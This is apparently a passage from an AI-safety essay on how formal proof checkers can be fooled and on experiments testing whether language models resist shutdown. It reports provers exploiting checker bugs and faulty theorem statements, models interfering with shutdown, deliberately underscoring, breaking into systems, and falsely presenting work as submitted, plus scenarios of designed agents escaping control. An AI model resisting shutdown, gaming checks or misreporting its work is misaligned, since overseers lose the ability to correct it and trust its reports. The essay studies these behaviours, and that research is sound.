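*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces one of the solutions to miniF2F and two to PutnamBench, both collections of test problems. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. The bug probably had little effect on the model's published scores. Jason Rute, another member of the Lean community, expected the miniF2F score to change by a single problem. But he thought it suspicious that a trick for triggering the bug was common in proofs by the smaller version of the model.

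The same weakness appeared in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which ran the smaller model with an old version of Lean. One of its proofs had the usual parts of a proof by induction and passed a scan for the word "sorry". But when the researchers used one line of code to have Lean list everything the proof assumed, the list included the placeholder for a missing proof.

DeepSeek trained its model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the checker accepted its file. A prover can therefore learn to produce accepted files that contain no proof. Like the evolved circuits that picked up radio signals, the model may only have repeated what scored well, without wanting its files accepted or knowing that its proofs had gaps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", but three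 bad proofs aren't enough to establish that.

The kernel can have faults too. In July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program running alongside the kernel could have used the fault to make the kernel accept a proof of anything, even a contradiction. According to the release note, such a program already had more direct ways to cheat, and the fault didn't affect comparator, a separate tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that might be attempts to cheat.

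### Proving the wrong theorem

A perfect kernel would still check only the statement in the file, which may differ from the theorem people had in mind. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who forgets this can easily write a false statement when they meant a true one, or the reverse. For example, a − b + b = a holds in ordinary arithmetic, but with natural numbers in Lean it fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 3.

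Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such mistakes in about 10,000 problems from five widely used test sets and their variants. Their software raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases it proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem was false. These figures don't give an error rate, because many of the variants contain the same problems.

Some faulty statements are easier to prove than the intended ones. If a statement's assumptions contradict one another, anything follows from them. Thomas Zhu of the Lean community described a miniF2F problem whose formal statement was faulty and which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had apparently solved by deriving a contradiction. He suspected that the model had learned during training to recognise and exploit such errors. The kernel worked correctly in this case, because the file did prove the statement it contained.

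This affects the abstract reading too. If the formal statement doesn't match the original theorem, an AI that cares only about finding a valid proof of the formal statement can succeed completely, with no bug or tampering, and leave the people who wanted the original theorem with nothing. Having another AI review the statement may not catch the error. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a project to formalize part of statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI. The AI kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples showing that the statements were false.

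### What mathematicians accept

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced an AI-generated solution to a problem about fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two don't match. At one step, the written proof needs bounds on four extra derivatives to control a function. The Lean version uses a different argument that needs five, so its result is weaker at that step.

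In an example from the same paper, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the written proof was sound.

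Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So Lean's acceptance of the code supports the theorem, but gives much less support to the written proof.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs come with Lean versions and that more will follow. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). To believe one of those results, a mathematician has to trust Lean and check that the formal statement matches the claim, but she doesn't have to follow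 the proof. Somebody still has to work through the argument for the rest.

The need for that became clear within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about proofs without a Lean version.

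Acceptance also depends on whether anyone wants to read the work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London found only seven of thirty manuscripts in his field relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the texts, he would probably have deleted them. Whether a proof gets read can therefore depend on who sends it.

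Sometimes only a small group can read a proof. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The computation had finished and the result was in a file, but an AI that wanted mathematicians to accept its theorem would still have had to wait for the committee's decision, and would have had a reason to care what its members thought. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's model has such a goal.

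### When people build what the AI designed

Mennen thought his own proposal could go catastrophically wrong if people built a machine from the AI's design. His AI cares only about a toy world, but the thing it designs might contain an agent. Once built, the machine may be harder to take back than a bad proof.

Suppose the AI designs a bridge with a control program that tightens the cables in high wind. If the program follows fixed instructions, it should behave much the same in our world as in the toy one. But the AI might instead design a program that works out what sort of world it is in and then decides what to do. In the toy world, this program would learn the toy physics and look after the bridge, so it would pass every simulated test. Once engineers built the bridge in our world, the same program could find people to manipulate and computers to hack. The tests wouldn't have revealed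 this, because the toy world has no people or computers like these.

The AI that designed the bridge may not object to being shut down, but shutting it down wouldn't stop the control program, which is now running somewhere else. That program's goal concerns a physical bridge, so it has the usual instrumental reason to stay on.

Mennen suggested stopping the AI from designing agents, or finding a reliable way to detect agents in its designs. He also suggested allowing only agents that care only about the toy world and build only agents of the same kind. He thought that if someone could state that last condition precisely, people might even use such an AI to design better AIs and inspect each one before running it. A commenter replied that this would be much more valuable with a recipe, or at least a proof that one exists. Mennen agreed, and accepted that it might be about as hard as making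 a general-purpose AI safe, though he didn't expect it to be.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model that predicts text and has no hidden agent inside it. The model has no wants or memory, and can think ahead for only the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

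The model writes the program because a program like this is a good answer to the question, not because it is trying to become an agent. In the story, nothing happens if the user reads the code and decides not to run it. If the user does run it, the model's answers lead to more programs, which start to coordinate, keep records and shut down rival copies. Together, these programs pursue paperclips in a way that no single answer from the model does.

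This is fiction, and the programs succeed only if a great deal goes right. Even in the story, the code might crash, and the model has made up the command for calling itself. But even without the dramatic ending, a system with no reason to preserve itself can still write a program that acts to keep itself running once somebody starts it. The user's decision not to run the code is then a more important safeguard than the model's lack of wants, and that safeguard disappears if the user has let the model run code without asking.

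Tamsin Leake's QACI plan relies on the AI's output having large effects. Leake, who works on AI alignment at the organisation Orthogonal, wants to give an AI a mathematical problem whose solution would also be an output that saves the world. A formula would score each possible output, and the AI would look for one with a high score. It would have no reason to choose an answer that pleased or persuaded people but scored badly.

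The formula is mathematical, but it refers to a world that contains the AI. The problem is to find which action the AI, as a part of the universe, should take for the universe to turn out best. The AI can't calculate the whole history of the universe, so it would have to make good guesses. Leake rejects the simpler idea of asking for the output that makes the AI's future observations look good, because the AI could tamper with its own inputs.

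Even so, Leake says the machine needs strong isolation from everything except its output. The plan doesn't train the AI to avoid causing harm by other routes, such as attacks on hardware, so engineers would have to block those routes themselves. Leake accepts this in exchange for a narrower and clearer goal. One commenter objected that an AI under so many constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it worked at all. The commenter preferred a system whose abilities people could increase gradually.

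Isolating an AI can't make its output safe. Alice's verifier lets out one bit and, by Bob's standard, achieves nothing. But Leake's AI would send out an answer meant to change the whole world, so if the formula gave the wrong answer a high score, isolation wouldn't protect anyone who acted on it.

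## What shutdown tests on current models show

Nobody has built Mennen's bridge designer or Minsky's theorem prover, but researchers have given language models simple maths problems and then warned them that the computer would shut down before they could finish. These experiments combine a purely mathematical task with a physical shutdown, so they are probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether an AI with a computational task would protect its machine.

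### Maths problems on a machine about to shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies whether people can keep AI systems under control, ran the best-known experiments. They gave each model a set of problems in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it could run commands. The model had to request the problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. After a few problems, a message warned that requesting the next one would shut the computer down. A shutdown would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The researchers counted the runs in which the model interfered with the shutdown.

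In Palisade's first report, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Nobody had told it to allow a shutdown in those runs, so it may have treated the shutdown as another obstacle to finishing its task. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 and two other OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet always obeyed the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, even without it.

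Schlatter and colleagues published a journal paper on the experiments in January 2026. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper on how language models write about their own ending, reports interference rates as high as 97% despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Other rates were much lower. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini interfered in 23.4% of about 1,000 runs under one such instruction, according to BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses.

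Some critics thought the models had conflicting instructions, since Palisade had told them both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. Palisade therefore wrote clearer instructions. One version told the model to allow the shutdown even if it hadn't completed the task, and OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs. When another version added that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, interference became less common but didn't disappear.

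Palisade also moved the instruction into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and interference rose. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize these instructions over user requests, so interference should have fallen, and Palisade couldn't explain why it didn't.

### Google DeepMind's reply

In July 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. Looking around the system first, or trying to submit its answers early, counted as a failure.

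| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if a warning came | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown mattered more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model | 100% |

The researchers also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. In the runs where it was told to allow shutdown but didn't, this reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Some failures occurred because Gemini did nothing at all, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearest instructions also told it to keep requesting problems.

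The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in over 500 runs. The true rate could still be above zero. If something never happens in *n* runs, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, which is 0.3% for 1,000 runs and 0.6% for 500. Even these rates are far below those in Palisade's experiments.

Google DeepMind concluded that the environment provides little evidence that models value survival for its own sake. The researchers didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought nobody could measure it in this environment because models react so strongly to small changes in wording. They saw the behaviour as a risk of accidents, in which a model causes harm because it misunderstands what people want.

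This explanation doesn't easily account for the results of Palisade's clearer prompts. Some models disobeyed the shutdown instruction even when told that it took priority over every other instruction, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the ones it had written. Its researchers took this as more evidence that models are too sensitive to wording. That may be right, but someone who wants to switch off an AI can't rely on having found the wording that works.

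BlueDot has published an independent check by a participant in one of its programmes, who spent a week in December 2025 testing o4-mini with Palisade's code and more lenient measure. The model interfered in 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. If the rate had still been 15%, the chance of no interference in 100 runs would have been about 1 in 11 million (0.85^100).

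The new instructions clearly made a difference, at least for this model, but 100 runs can't rule out a rate of 2% or 3%. The participant also changed the system prompt, the user's message and the wording around the problems at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

### A dispute about what obedience shows

A commenter on Google DeepMind's reply thought the reply missed what was interesting about the experiments. The commenter argued that a model may well work out that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but give more weight to explicit instructions. Clear instructions would hide this reasoning without removing it. The commenter doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful action that might help an AI achieve its goals, and expected longer and harder training tasks to make such reasoning more influential.

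One of the researchers replied by separating two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it sees that shutdown would stop it from finishing a particular task. In the general kind, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought that instruction-following and the narrow kind explained all the results, so the experiments weren't evidence for the general kind. The commenter answered that people had been worried about the narrow reasoning all along, and that a more capable model would only have to notice that the same reasoning applies to many other tasks.

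An AI that wants a computation carried out has enough reason to resist shutdown if protecting its machine improves the odds of finishing, as it did with the 100-hour job. The commenter therefore seems right that a model doesn't need a general wish to survive in order to resist. But the researcher is right that if a model is unsure which of two orders to obey, its resistance is weak evidence of how strongly it wants anything.

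### Survival, the task or the score

A model that interferes with a shutdown while solving maths problems might value its own survival, might want the problems solved (which is close to the event reading), or might act as though a hidden grader will score its answers (a form of the output reading). All three would make it keep the computer on until it has submitted its answers, so Palisade's basic experiment can't distinguish between them. The three explanations predict different behaviour in other situations.

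| Change to the experiment | It values its survival | It wants the problems solved | It acts as if a grader will score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has already submitted its answers | Resists | Doesn't resist | Doesn't resist |
| A copy will solve the remaining problems | Resists, unless it counts the copy as itself | Doesn't resist | Resists if it expects a score for its own run |
| It gets full marks for allowing the shutdown | Resists | Resists | Doesn't resist |

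These predictions assume that the model cares about only one thing and believes what people tell it. A model that wanted to survive but cared more about obeying instructions could comply in every row.

Google DeepMind ran the test in the first row. Its researchers reused the less clear instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all of its more than 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all of their more than 500 runs. This is good evidence against a strong wish to survive, since a model with that wish would have had as much reason to resist shutdown after the task as during it. The test can't show whether the models wanted the problems solved or only wanted the marks for solving them.

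Other evidence about survival is mixed. Palisade told some models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. All of these models then interfered with shutdown substantially more often, but Palisade thought they had probably realised that the story was fictional. Models like these run on their developers' servers, so shutting down the sandbox wouldn't have destroyed them. They might have been playing the part of an AI that fights for its life, a familiar character in their training text.

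Nobody seems to have run the test in the second row in Palisade's environment. Google DeepMind came close by warning Gemini that a newer model would replace it, but didn't tell Gemini that the newer model would finish its problems. A better version would tell the model that a copy on another machine has its answers so far and will solve the rest. If the model then stopped interfering with shutdown, that would suggest its goal was to get the problems solved, regardless of which machine solved them.

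*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests attitudes to replacement by asking a model to decide whether a software upgrade should go ahead. In one version, the model is the system already in use, and in the other it is the candidate that would replace it. The model is counted as biased towards self-preservation if it invents costs of switching when it is the system in use but dismisses the same costs when it is the candidate. This means a model can't get a good result just by claiming not to mind replacement. But the test measures what a model recommends in an imagined situation, and a model might recommend itself because it rates itself as the better system.

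The grader explanation comes from how developers train these models. In much of their reinforcement learning, a program checks the model's answer and scores it, as a proof checker does for a theorem-proving model. A model might act as if such a program were always scoring it. Or it might have no aim and only repeat what earned rewards in training, like systems at the middle level of Byrnes's scale of self-preserving behaviour.

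One reader of Palisade's results ran a test close to the one in the third row. The reader rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule that gave the model points for completing its task, unless a shutdown warning arrived. After a warning, the model could earn points only by letting the shutdown happen. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided the shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. When the reader added a warning much like Palisade's that the model would never run again, no model avoided shutdown in more than 2 of 100 runs.

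That last result is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. It supports the grader explanation less than it first seems to, because the scoring rule also made completely clear what the model should do. Google DeepMind got the same compliance without mentioning points. The reader had also adjusted the wording by testing it on two of the models. A cleaner experiment would keep Palisade's less clear instructions and guarantee full marks whether or not the shutdown went ahead. A model aiming to solve the problems would still have a reason to interfere, while one aiming only for marks would not.

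Models sometimes reason about how someone will grade, reward or monitor them, and not only about the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "metagaming". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concludes that OpenAI's agents seemed to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to understand how a test would score them.

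### When the proper way to finish is blocked

Palisade's maths problems are an unusual task for an AI that can operate a computer, and a model may treat the shutdown as a puzzle. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) therefore built seven office-like tasks for *Instrumental Choices* in which breaking a rule could help a model finish. In one of them, the model has to analyse data and submit the results before somebody decommissions its computer. It may request more time or submit what it can, but it must not interfere with the decommissioning controls.

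Of 1,680 runs across ten models, 86 (5.1%) included forbidden or questionable shortcuts. Several of the tasks were about money or access to equipment, so this figure isn't a rate of shutdown resistance. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none.

The researchers changed one feature of the tasks at a time and ran each version 210 times. With ordinary instructions and a proper way to finish, models took the shortcut in 4 runs (about 2%). When the proper way was blocked, they took it in 37 (about 18%). Stressing that success was critical made no difference, and adding that the model's existence was at stake lowered the rate slightly. When the researchers permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs, but this fell to about 0.5% when the shortcut no longer helped with the task.

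This pattern is much more consistent with a model trying to finish a task than with one trying to survive. A model trying to survive should have reacted to a threat to its existence. A model trying to finish a task should take a shortcut mainly when nothing else works, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found in an AI-assisted review that the models had tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 cases confirmed as genuine shortcuts.

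Some runs look more like the output reading. Two models in the decommissioning task presented an analysis as submitted, with a valid signature, although the official submission had never succeeded. This would satisfy a goal of having a record that says the results were properly submitted, but not a goal of actually submitting them. The researchers don't claim that the models meant to deceive anyone, and a model can also be wrong about what it has done.

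*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, by Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, describes another apparent case of self-preservation. A model takes an arithmetic test and finds a document saying that if it scores above 50%, it won't be deployed and will lose some of its abilities through further training. DeepSeek's R1 could get nearly every question right, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the testers wanted a low score, because they had said they were checking whether they could deploy it.

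After Kroiz and Singh removed that sentence and made other changes, R1's rate fell to about 4% to 7%, depending on the version, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from about 32% to zero. They concluded that confusion about what people wanted explained the behaviour. The conclusion is less secure for o3 because researchers couldn't see its full reasoning, as *Why Did My Model Do That?* acknowledges. The changes also made the threat less prominent, and one version labelled it as a note for developers that models should ignore. The results show at least that neither model reliably acted on the threat once it was less prominent.

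### Stop requests in the middle of a job

Much of the newest evidence is about ordinary software work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) takes a recording of an AI agent partway through a programming task, inserts a request to stop, and tests what a model does next. The study covered seven models and 150 recorded sessions, with six kinds of request inserted at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their operator.

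Refusals were rare. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

Removing the signature check changed the results greatly. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files and search results that the model read while working. The model was supposed to keep working when it came across these. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

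| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

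Without the signature check, Fable 5 refused to stop 23% of the time. When it could check who was asking, it always stopped on these tasks, and it ignored all but one of the fake requests. Its refusals therefore seem to reflect doubt about the request more than a drive to keep running. Gemini refused much less often without the check, but almost anyone who could plant a sentence in a file could have stopped it.

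Doubt about the requests doesn't explain all the refusals. In the developer conversations, about 61% came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi was told to stop because its budget was almost gone, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench Verified, refusals rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% at the end, as one might expect if models are more reluctant to stop when they have nearly finished. Refusals didn't rise this way on the command-line tasks, and Qwen refused most often near the beginning, when it was more suspicious of the requests.

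Survival isn't one of the main reasons that Biyani and colleagues list, although their "other" category might include it. Models gave no explanation for about half of their refusals on SWE-bench Verified. When a model did give a reason, it may not have been the real cause. In 77% of the refusals without the signature check, the model just kept working. It may have considered the request and rejected it, or it may have hardly noticed it.

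Cancelling the task produced the fewest refusals in all three settings. The cancellation message said that the team no longer wanted the work and wouldn't use the changes, but it didn't order the model to stop. A model that wanted to keep running would have had as much reason to resist this as any other request. A model that wanted to finish the task for its own sake should also have continued, because a cancelled task is still unfinished. The models seem to have wanted to finish the work mainly as long as somebody wanted it, whereas Bostrom's pi-calculating AI would keep calculating even if nobody wanted the result.

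These tests are also limited in practice because the researchers blocked the commands that models tried to run, and a model that agreed to stop didn't actually shut down. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent could get a perfect result by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. The pi-calculating AI might well prefer that approach, since it would avoid a confrontation.

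### What the companies report

The companies' own tests of their newest models mostly cover behaviour close to shutdown resistance. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model with a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Like a shutdown order, an impossible task can make a model choose between failing and breaking a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI warns, however, that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

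Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. This judgement is too broad to show how often the model resists shutdown. Anthropic also reports that another of its models, Sonnet 5, mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may behave worse because it thinks resistance is the solution, as Gemini's speculation about a hidden puzzle suggests.

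Biyani and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using real developers' conversations. Two other AI models rated how likely each transcript was to be a test. With the stop request included, the developer conversations scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for genuine uses of AI. The programming benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. So the low refusal rate in the developer conversations probably wasn't just because the models were behaving well in an obvious test, although the ratings don't show whether the tested models believed they were being tested.

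### A task in a prompt and a goal from training

A model in one of these experiments gets its task from a few lines of text, but it keeps whatever inclinations its training gave it. These may include obeying instructions, finishing tasks, pleasing a grader and sounding like a helpful assistant. When Gemini abandons its maths problems because the instructions say that shutdown comes first, it shows that solving them was never its final goal. An AI whose training had given it that goal wouldn't necessarily give the problems up so easily.

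No model in these tests is known to have a purely computational goal, so the tests can't be used to check Mennen's claim about an AI that cares only about the mathematical object. A model that allows a shutdown may be indifferent to the machine, as Mennen's AI would be, or it may be following instructions. Even in Palisade's experiments, the model had to submit its answers, so at most they bear on an AI that wants a computation to happen or wants somebody to receive the result.

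Biyani and colleagues suggest running their tests on models trained to have bad goals, and on models told to choose their own goals. Researchers could run a similar experiment by training a small model to find good solutions to one mathematical problem, without ever rewarding it for obeying people, and then giving it a way to delay its shutdown. They would still have to find out whether the model's goal was to find a solution, to keep searching or to get a high score.
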